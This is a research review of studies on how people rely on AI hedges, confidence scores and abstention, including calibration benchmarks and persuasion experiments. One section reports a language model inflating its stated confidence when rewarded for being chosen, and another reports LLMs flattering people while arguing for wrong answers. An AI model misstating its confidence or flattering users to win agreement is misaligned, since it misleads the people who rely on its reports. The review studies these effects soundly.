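Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people read phrases that the language models of 2023 commonly produced. They asked 25 people 106 questions about the capitals of obscure countries and showed them only the opening words of an answer from an AI called Marvin. For each question, people chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. Some of the results were:

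| Marvin's opening words | Share who relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Each of the 25 people accounts for four percentage points, so small gaps mean little. But 17 relied on "likely" and only six on "probable", and the low figure for "probable" resembles the low ratings for "probably" in the 2018 studies. People relied on plain statements, such as "It's Nouakchott", 86% of the time and on openly confident ones 89% of the time, so a model that leaves out its doubts is accepted nearly as often as one that claims to be certain.

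Participants never saw an answer in this experiment, so it measured only how acceptance varied with the phrase. In a follow-up, 25 new people saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each of 50 questions whether they had decided well. Marvin used confident phrases only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. In the early rounds, people relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones, and they made the right decision 97% of the time overall. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who were not trying. Still, people can evidently judge well which answers to rely on when the adviser's wording matches its accuracy, though the wording of real models matched their accuracy poorly at the time.

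Zhou and colleagues also traced those models' infrequent hedging partly to the human ratings used in training. In public datasets of people's choices between pairs of answers, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. This slight preference against hedging was much stronger in a reward model, a program trained on such choices to score answers automatically. On questions about capitals, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, confident ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. Training a model to match raters' preferences can therefore remove phrases that would help users decide when to check an answer.

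The effect of a phrase also depends on what surrounds it. In *REL-A.I.* (2024), the same team ran three experiments with 50 people each, using a similar game. People relied on moderately confident phrases less when they came from an AI that usually sounded certain than when they came from one that usually sounded doubtful. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the AI seem about 33% warmer but raised reliance by less than 2% on average. Reliance differed widely between people, however, and closely followed what each person thought of the AI. It was about 30% higher among people who saw the AI as more competent. It also rose with perceived warmth, but that link was weaker.

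### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested whether an AI's hedges make people more accurate. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory, and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the last, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

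| Group | Answer matched the AI's | Accuracy | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by nine percentage points. They also made people less willing to use the AI. This matches the low ratings for unsure advisers in the sports studies, except that here the hedges people disliked made them more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and those effects could be due to chance. The two kinds of hedge differed clearly only in how willing people were to use the AI. Their effects on agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that first-person wording works better.

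Participants' explanations of the hedges suggest that they partly distinguished an unsure adviser from uncertain advice. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often attributed them to a hard question or conflicting sources (52%, compared with 41%).

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Even so, the hedges seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, probably by prompting them to check. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and a search tends to show whether an answer is right. When the AI was wrong, people in this group gave the correct answer 52% of the time if it hedged and 44% if it didn't. When the AI was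 right, they were correct 89% of the time with a hedge and 92% without.

The benefit also seems to have spread to answers without a hedge. Participants in the first-person group overcame 44% of the AI's unhedged wrong answers, while those who never saw a hedge overcame 33% of its wrong answers. Seeing the AI express doubt on some questions may have made people warier of it on others. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs a direct test.

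Hedging at random can also do harm. On the figures above, a first-person hedge gains about eight percentage points when the AI is wrong and loses three when it is right, so it helps on average only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. The impersonal hedge gained 15 points on wrong answers and lost 12 on right ones, which puts its threshold at about 57%. These rough estimates assume that people would react to a more accurate AI in the same way. The AI in the experiment was right only half the time, which made caution unusually useful. The AI's low accuracy also explains why the people without AI did best. Among them, 93% searched the internet themselves, compared with 19% of those who had the AI without hedges.

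### Marking words, steps or whole answers

Readers can't tell from a single hedge at the start of a long answer which part to doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three more detailed ways of showing uncertainty with an answer that showed none. Its 192 participants answered eight medical questions with the help of written answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model's answers were again right half the time. One display gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another showed the answer as a diagram of a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third shaded words in red, using darker shades for words the model had assigned a lower probability as it wrote.

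| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading the words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, a statistically significant increase. Agreement with right and wrong answers rose by about six percentage points each, so people accepted more answers but were no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The shading may have made the AI look more open about its weaknesses, or the many unshaded words may have reassured people. A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true, since a model can split probability between two good ways of phrasing a fact and assign high probability to the words of a false statement.

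People who saw the diagram checked the AI's answers less. They clicked on a source link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when the answer showed no uncertainty, and ran a web search for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own final answers. Part of the reduction in checking may have been sensible, because people with the diagram searched the web for 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. People who saw no uncertainty showed no significant difference of this kind. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without going elsewhere. If so, they judged it no better than the other groups did, because accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the four groups.

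The displays differed in more than level of detail. The diagram also rearranged the answer into arguments, and the researchers estimated uncertainty differently for the words than for the other two displays. They wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of real models, so they did not select answers by how well the scores matched the truth. Marking parts of an answer might still improve discrimination if the scores were better.

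People can't check everything in a long answer. In *U-Lens* (2026), Mei, Liu and colleagues built a tool that groups the doubtful parts of an answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people verified answers with this tool and with ordinary confidence marks, and could make only a limited number of checks. With the tool, they verified more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The sample was small, and the task was to find doubtful claims, so the study did not test whether the tool improves the decisions people make with an answer.

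## Learning to correct for an AI that is over- or underconfident

An AI's stated confidence can track its accuracy but still be consistently too high or too low. For example, answers it gives with 90% confidence might be right 75% of the time. Someone who uses the same AI every day could perhaps learn to adjust for this. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can do so and how quickly.

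### Fifty trials with a miscalibrated AI

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online and gave each of them 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour an AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and found out immediately whether they were right. Each correct judgment earned them one cent, on top of a $1.25 payment.

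The two colours always had the same number of dots, so people could do well only by working out what the AI's confidence meant. The AI counted as right on half of the trials, so someone who always accepted or always rejected its answer would score 50%.

The researchers generated the confidence scores with a signal detection model, which draws the scores for right and wrong answers from two separate bell curves. They set up the curves in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the stated confidence. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1 and 88% has log-odds of 2. Each curve had a standard deviation of 0.5, and their centres were always 2 units apart, so they barely overlapped. In every condition, a judge who used the best cut-off would be right 97% of the time. Only the position of the curves differed:

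| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Best cut-off | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 50%, with low scores meaning right | 42% | 69% |

People learned in all four conditions. In the first ten trials with the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. By then they did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one.

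Participants also had to learn how to interpret the standard AI's scores, because they were not calibrated in the usual sense. Under the researchers' model, an answer shown with 60% confidence was right about 96% of the time. A judge who accepted every answer above 50% and rejected the rest would have been right about 97% of the time with the standard AI and about 75% with the overconfident and underconfident ones. Participants were much less accurate than that at first, so many of them were not taking the scores at face value.

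The reversed condition was much harder. People initially did worse than chance because they trusted the AI most when it was wrong. 44% never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they were right on more than 60% of the last 20 trials. Random guessing would meet that threshold about 13% of the time, so the true share of non-learners may be slightly higher.

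### A model of how people learn

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that people convert the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of its accuracy:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

The intercept *b* is a person's baseline trust in the AI, and the slope *w* is their sensitivity to its confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every confidence score at face value, while someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores.

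Li and Steyvers estimate that people began with an average intercept *b* of 0.60 and an average slope *w* of 0.69. When the AI states 50% (log-odds of 0), the perceived log-odds are 0.60, or an accuracy of about 65%. When it states 90% (log-odds of 2.20), they are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or about 89%. People therefore initially trusted the AI too much when it was unsure and took its high scores roughly at face value. *w* varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so some probably took higher scores to mean lower accuracy at first.

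After each trial, the error is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the perceived accuracy. The person then changes *b* by a learning rate times the error, and *w* by another learning rate times the error times the log-odds of the stated confidence. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning. Li and Steyvers let the learning rates differ between trials on which the AI was right and trials on which it was wrong.

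Suppose the overconfident AI states 90% and is wrong, giving an error of −0.89. With the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for this condition (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*), *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and *w* falls from 0.69 to 0.59. This one confident mistake lowers the person's trust in every score, so they now treat a stated 90% as about 82% and a stated 50% as 55%.

By the fiftieth trial, average *b* had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. In these two conditions and the standard one, *w* had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. With these values, people would start to believe the overconfident AI at a stated confidence of about 66%, not far from the best cut-off of 75%. They would start to believe the underconfident AI at about 29%, close to the best cut-off of 25%.

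The rise in *w* may partly reflect a change in how people answered. In the model, someone who thinks the AI is 65% likely to be right answers "correct" 65% of the time. Someone who always chose the more likely answer would appear to have a very high *w*, so people who just started choosing it more often would seem to have become more sensitive to the scores. The model matched participants' actual answers on 75% of trials.

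In the reversed condition, those who learned ended with an average *w* of −2.15, so they were reading the confidence scale in reverse. The non-learners ended at 0.01. They had stopped trusting high scores, but they treated confidence as meaningless when it was an excellent guide if read in reverse.

Li and Steyvers also found that people learned most from the answers that revealed most about the AI. Baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers when the AI was overconfident, and faster after right answers when it was underconfident. Li and Steyvers describe this as strategic, but participants could not have known in advance which answers would be informative, so the different rates may just describe how learning went in each condition.

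### What a listener can and cannot correct

The scores were equally informative in all four conditions because the two bell curves always overlapped by the same small amount. Overconfidence shifted both curves upward, and people could correct for this by raising their cut-off.

Practice cannot make up for greater overlap between the curves of the AI's confidence scores when it is right and when it is wrong. If the centres of the curves are *d* standard deviations apart and the AI is right half the time, the best accuracy anyone can reach from the scores alone is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Steyvers used a *d* of 4. The best possible accuracy drops to 84% when *d* is 2, to 69% when *d* is 1 and to 50% when *d* is 0.

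If an AI states 98% confidence in every answer but is right 82% of the time, a person who gets feedback can learn to treat 98% as 82%. The person then has an accurate view of the AI's overall reliability, but still can't tell which 18% of answers are wrong.

An AI that is right 82% of the time and states 82% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration and separation therefore need separate measurements, and separation matters more to a judge who can learn from feedback.

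### When an AI gains from being chosen

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI that has a reason to misstate its confidence. In the game, a user has a task worth 1.00. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay the AI 0.10 to try. The AI sees whether the task is easy for it (an 85% chance of success) or hard (15%), and reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She should delegate only if the AI's chance of success is above 60%.

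Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game, meaning that at least one side could gain by changing its behaviour. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, so the AI could give a high report on a hard task without hurting its reputation.

They next put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the AI's role and gave it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. If half of all tasks were easy, the model would succeed on about 60% of the tasks where it reported high confidence, compared with 85% if its reports were honest. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model overstated its chances would gain almost nothing by delegating, because she couldn't tell which high reports were overstated.

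The researchers also gave the model real multiple-choice maths questions, without telling it how likely it was to succeed. It answered each question once with a plain request for its confidence and once inside the game:

| | Plain request | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
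| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. A user who gets feedback could learn to correct for this. But the gap in the model's confidence between right and wrong answers also halved, and a user cannot recover that lost information. In the game, 56% of the model's confidence reports were exactly 100%.

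Arghal and colleagues estimated users' losses by combining the model's behaviour in the first experiment with two simulated users. One took the model's reports at face value, while the other knew how the model reported and responded as well as possible. The trusting user lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest AI. She could not have recovered 71% of that loss by knowing how the model behaved, because it came from missing information.

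The game's instructions described the model as a "strategic" agent and directed it to maximise its own payoff. The experiment therefore shows how such an incentive can affect one model's reports, but does not show that commercial chatbots inflate their confidence to win users. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human ratings could create a similar incentive without anyone intending it. More than half of the increase in overconfidence came from a fall in accuracy during the game, and they did not find out why accuracy fell.

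### How well current models' confidence tracks their accuracy

In measurements from 2026, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy varies greatly with the model and the questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. It grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap across the groups. The average was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for the older GPT-4o. The models were right on 85% to 91% of the questions, so a gap of 6 points is fairly small.

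Confidence is much less reliable on very hard questions. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, lists calibration error as well as accuracy for most models. The top model is right on 54.8% of questions and has a calibration error of 39 points. The next two have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51 points. Models have improved a lot since the test first appeared, when every model had an accuracy below 10% and an error above 80 points. The test probably makes models look worse than they are in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that several earlier models had answered incorrectly.

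ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models in a way that rewards both calibration and separation. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. On their four-choice questions, someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident, but its higher scores reliably went with more accurate answers, which makes it the kind of AI whose bias people could learn to correct.

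*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) examines separation in two newer models. Sánchez had each model answer 41 questions about a set of financial documents, three times each. When he gave them only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but it was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. It was right on 95% of the answers where it stated at least 90% confidence and on 65% of those where it stated between 80% and 89%.

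The difference matters to a user who can check only some of the answers. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, a user who checked every answer with stated confidence below 90% would have checked 37 of Fable 5's 118 scored answers and found 14 of its 23 errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same user would have checked only 5 of 123 answers and found 4 of its 26 errors. These numbers are small. Sánchez's automatic grader also marked some correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so both models may be less overconfident than they appear.

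Models may also have better information about their accuracy than they state. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four ways to measure confidence on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that models assigned internally to the possible answers were the best calibrated, and the numbers models stated when asked were the worst. Calibration was also better in English than in the other six languages tested. Ordinary chatbot users do not see the internal probabilities, so they have to learn from the less well-calibrated numbers that models state.

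### From the experiment to everyday use

Li and Steyvers set the AI's accuracy at 50% so that people could do better than chance only by learning what the scores meant. Learning this helps less when the AI is more accurate. In Sánchez's test with irrelevant documents, someone who accepted all of Fable 5's scored answers would have judged 81% of them correctly. Rejecting those with a stated confidence below 60% would have raised that to only 84%. A more accurate AI also gives people fewer errors to learn from. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes about five errors in 50 trials, compared with 25 at 50% accuracy.

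Participants also learned the correct answer after every trial, whether or not they had accepted the AI's. Outside the laboratory, people often have to look or pay for that information, and Sah and colleagues found that people bought it less often when the adviser was confident. In Arghal and colleagues' game, users see how the AI performs only if they delegate to it. Feedback that depends on delegating would correct overconfidence more easily than underconfidence, because users who accept overconfident advice will see some of it fail, while those who reject an underconfident AI never find out that it would have been right.

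Because the dots gave no useful information, Li and Steyvers's participants had no opinion of their own to combine with the AI's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses mathematically how much harder learning becomes when people do have their own opinion. Someone with five levels of confidence in their own judgment, facing an AI with 11 possible scores, may have to learn the right decision for 55 combinations instead of for 11 scores. In the worst case, the total loss from wrong decisions during learning grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of combinations, so having five times as many would make the loss a little more than twice as large.

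Learning is easier if the chance that something is true always rises with both the person's confidence in it and the AI's. The person then needs to learn only one cut-off for the AI's confidence at each level of their own. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that this approach still worked on data from two experiments in which the pattern held only roughly. They tested it with a learning algorithm, and people may learn more slowly. Their analysis also assumes that the person always finds out the right answer.

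A correction that works on one subject may fail on another. Li and Steyvers's AI behaved the same way for all 50 trials. But Boie and colleagues found that the average gap between models' confidence and accuracy ranged from 4 percentage points on questions about skin to 14 on social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A doctor who had learned how far to trust a model's confidence about rashes would trust it too much about public health. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

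Chatbots usually express doubt in words, which may be harder to correct for than numbers. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated how confident 13 models were when they used phrases such as "I think" from how consistently each model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The confidence behind a phrase changed from task to task. For GPT-5, estimates based on the phrase were off by an average of 11 percentage points on the same task and 26 points on a different one.

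## AI advisers that are wrong and never say "I don't know"

An adviser who doesn't know enough can suspend judgment by declining to answer, rather than giving an answer with a hedge or a confidence score. Developers have mostly trained language models to answer even when they don't know enough. Two studies from 2026 tested what happens to people's judgment when an AI always gives an answer and the answer is wrong.

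### Film questions the AI could not answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their answers and could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty. Some could also consult an AI.

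The researchers chose details that people rarely describe in writing, so that a model trained mostly on text would tend to invent an answer. StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash answered live in the first experiment. In the other four experiments, participants saw one of three answers recorded earlier from the model. Monica drives a Toyota, but the recorded answers for her vehicle were a Fiat 500, a Fiat 600 and an Alfa Romeo.

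In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also had money at stake. They earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The percentages below are shares of all questions:

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
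| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI almost stopped declining to answer, and they got fewer questions right. Declining less often can't explain the drop in right answers, because a declined question doesn't count as right either. In Study 2 without stakes, people answered 55% of all questions wrong without the AI and 89% with it. Judging by the differences between the groups, about half of that increase came from questions people would otherwise have declined, and half from questions they would otherwise have got right.

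Many participants probably copied the AI's answers. Of the AI's 18 recorded answers, the answer key accepts one ("green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle) and arguably a second. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 6% to 11%, and participants who had the AI and no stakes scored 7% to 11%.

People with the AI were also much surer of themselves. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. When nothing was at stake, people without the AI gave an average rating of 29.6, close to the 28% they got right. People with the AI averaged 75.9, although they got only 10% right.

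Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline more often and that the AI would weaken this effect, but the AI did not weaken it. In Study 3, where participants were reminded of the payments with every question, stakes raised the share of declined questions by nine percentage points without the AI and six with it. In Study 2, where participants read about the payments only once, the increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

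Stakes also made people use the AI a little less. In Study 3 they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without stakes, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. Even with stakes, at the rates in Study 3, someone with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

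In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries now often do in search engines. The results were much the same, which is not very surprising, since people who had the choice had asked for the answer most of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants couldn't have known that, since nobody told them the right answers, and a person who expects a chatbot to be right more than half the time should give its answer under the payment rule. With a better model, that expectation would have been reasonable. When the researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others. The experiments therefore measure how a wrong answer affects people who have little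 reason to doubt it, not how often people get one.

The researchers counted empty boxes and random typing as declined answers, along with "I don't know". Some of these participants may have been skipping a hard question, and the AI gave them something easy to copy. If so, the fall in declined answers would reflect a change in effort more than a change in how much people think they need to know before answering. The researchers also didn't test an AI that is usually right, where such a fall could be mostly a benefit.

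Earlier in 2026, Shaw and Nave proposed the term "cognitive surrender" for people letting an AI's answer replace their own judgment. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was right, and people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect. The film experiments also measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not.

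### Talking people out of a right answer

Most people had little knowledge of their own to defend on the film questions. Jones and colleagues tested people who did have an opinion. In their third experiment, with 420 students, each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI always argued for the wrong answer to this question. On the four questions before it, the AI had argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time.

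Some students had a conversation with the AI. Others saw a single line stating which answer was correct, with no reasons, which the researchers call a static hint. Half of each group learned the right answer after each question. The table gives the share of students who gave up their right answer at the end:

| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
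| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

As in the first two experiments, only students with feedback learned to distrust an AI that had always been wrong. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that only about 3% of students would have switched by chance.

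Even with feedback, two-thirds of the students whose AI had a good record gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. People can use a good record to judge how reliable an adviser is on average, but it also gives them less reason to look for a rare error, which makes that error more harmful.

Conversations changed far more minds than hints did (42% against 17% overall). The adviser's record mattered for both, and there was no clear evidence that it mattered more in conversation. Students may have learned how often the AI's answer was right, as they might with any other signal, while the AI's arguments separately made it more persuasive.

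People trusted the LLM from the start. In the fourth experiment, where everyone had feedback, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. After four right answers the figure was 90%, not a significant increase. But the LLM had argued for the truth more often at the start, and when the researchers corrected for this, they estimated a rise from 74% to 90%. An LLM that had been right only half the time persuaded 55% of people on the last question. Human advisers' records made little difference, as they persuaded 51% of people after being right every time and 45% after being right half the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that advisers who did not understand the question explained even a right answer poorly, and so got less credit for it.

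People noticed some of the errors. On the first four questions of the third experiment, students who received no feedback and disagreed with the AI changed their minds 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. But those who had resisted wrong arguments were no warier of the AI on the last question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

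This advantage for the truth appeared only when people were confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the LLM conversations in which the AI's record could not have affected the result. Arguing for the right answer made almost no difference if the person had been 50% confident, but raised the AI's success by about 17 percentage points if the person had been 90% confident. This difference arose because people who were confidently right became harder to persuade. Static hints gave the truth no advantage, so the arguments themselves seem to have helped people spot a wrong answer.

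This protection is weakest on questions people are unsure about, which is where they most need advice. Confidence was also a poor guide to who needed protecting, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, though the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject did not resist wrong advice better. Those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

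The researchers also had a language model label what happened in all 3,563 conversations. When the person disagreed with the LLM at the start, the odds that the LLM would succeed were about 1.5 times as high if it flattered the person. They were 2.5 times as high if the flattery came in its first message, after adjusting for how the person had opened the conversation. The study did not assign flattery at random, so the LLM may have flattered people who already seemed friendly or persuadable. Persuasion also does not require flattery. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, but GPT-5 still persuaded most people.

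LLMs gave up their assigned answer in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong one. This is the closest these experiments come to an adviser that admits it may be wrong. Among people who had disagreed with the LLM, it persuaded 8% when it gave up its answer, compared with 71% when it didn't. Part of that difference must come from the people themselves, since the LLM gave up mostly when people argued back. GPT-5 never gave up its answer in 702 conversations, probably because it was better at following the instruction to keep arguing.

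### When an adviser should decline

Neither study tested an AI that declines to answer. In the film experiments, people without an AI were right two to four times as often as people who had an AI's answers. This suggests how much better people might have done if the AI had declined all six questions. But hearing an AI say that it doesn't know is different from not having one. It could encourage people to admit that they don't know either, or make them trust the answers the AI does give. An AI that declined when it was likely to be wrong would also give people some information about its reliability, even without feedback.

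On questions with two possible answers, the formula for accuracy gives a rule for when declining helps. Suppose the AI disagrees with a person's first answer, and let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong. If it says nothing and the person keeps the first answer, the person is right with probability *q*. If it speaks, the person is right with probability (1 − *q*)·*h* + *q*·(1 − *f*), where *h* and *f* are again the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow. Saying nothing is more accurate when

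*q* > *h* ÷ (*h* + *f*)

At the rates in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment (78% and 63%), the LLM should have given no advice whenever it was more than 55% likely to be wrong. At the rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets (34% and 20%), the threshold is 63%. The people in those datasets already rejected most wrong advice, so withholding advice would have prevented fewer errors.

An AI that declines more readily than this lowers accuracy, although it may still be worth having where a mistake does much more harm than a missed answer. The rule also assumes that declining one question doesn't affect how people treat the AI's advice on the next, but two experiments suggest that it does.

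### Experiments with an AI that sometimes gives no advice

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were clearly better than the rest. Participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

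The AI advised one group on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. This group saw only the words "No advice available" on two decisions, picked at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups to switch to one of the two better options, and the researchers counted how many people did.

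The effect differed significantly between people who rated their own financial skills highest and everyone else. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, 53.3% accepted the advice if the AI had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, 68.1% accepted the advice if the AI had sometimes been silent and 73.4% if it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance.

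Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts are more receptive to an AI that makes fewer recommendations because they find it tiring to keep weighing its recommendations against their own judgment. But when the selective AI gave no recommendation, the other AI recommended an alternative to whatever the participant had chosen, even if that choice was already one of the two good ones. Self-rated experts may have become less receptive because the AI had told them to change a good answer, rather than because it had advised too often.

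All of the advice in this experiment was sound, so the experiment could not show whether silence helps people reject bad advice. Accepting the advice did not always improve the decision, because a participant could switch from one good option to the other. In an exploratory analysis, self-rated experts who had used the selective AI were also more accurate afterwards. The AI was silent at random, regardless of what it knew, so any benefit came from how people reacted to the silences.

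In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested showing people an algorithm's advice only when it was likely to be more accurate than their own judgment. Their 1,096 participants each read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. The researchers knew the actual outcomes. The algorithm also made an estimate, and a second program, trained on 6,250 earlier human estimates to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person, determined whether to show it. If the advice was withheld, the person's first estimate became final.

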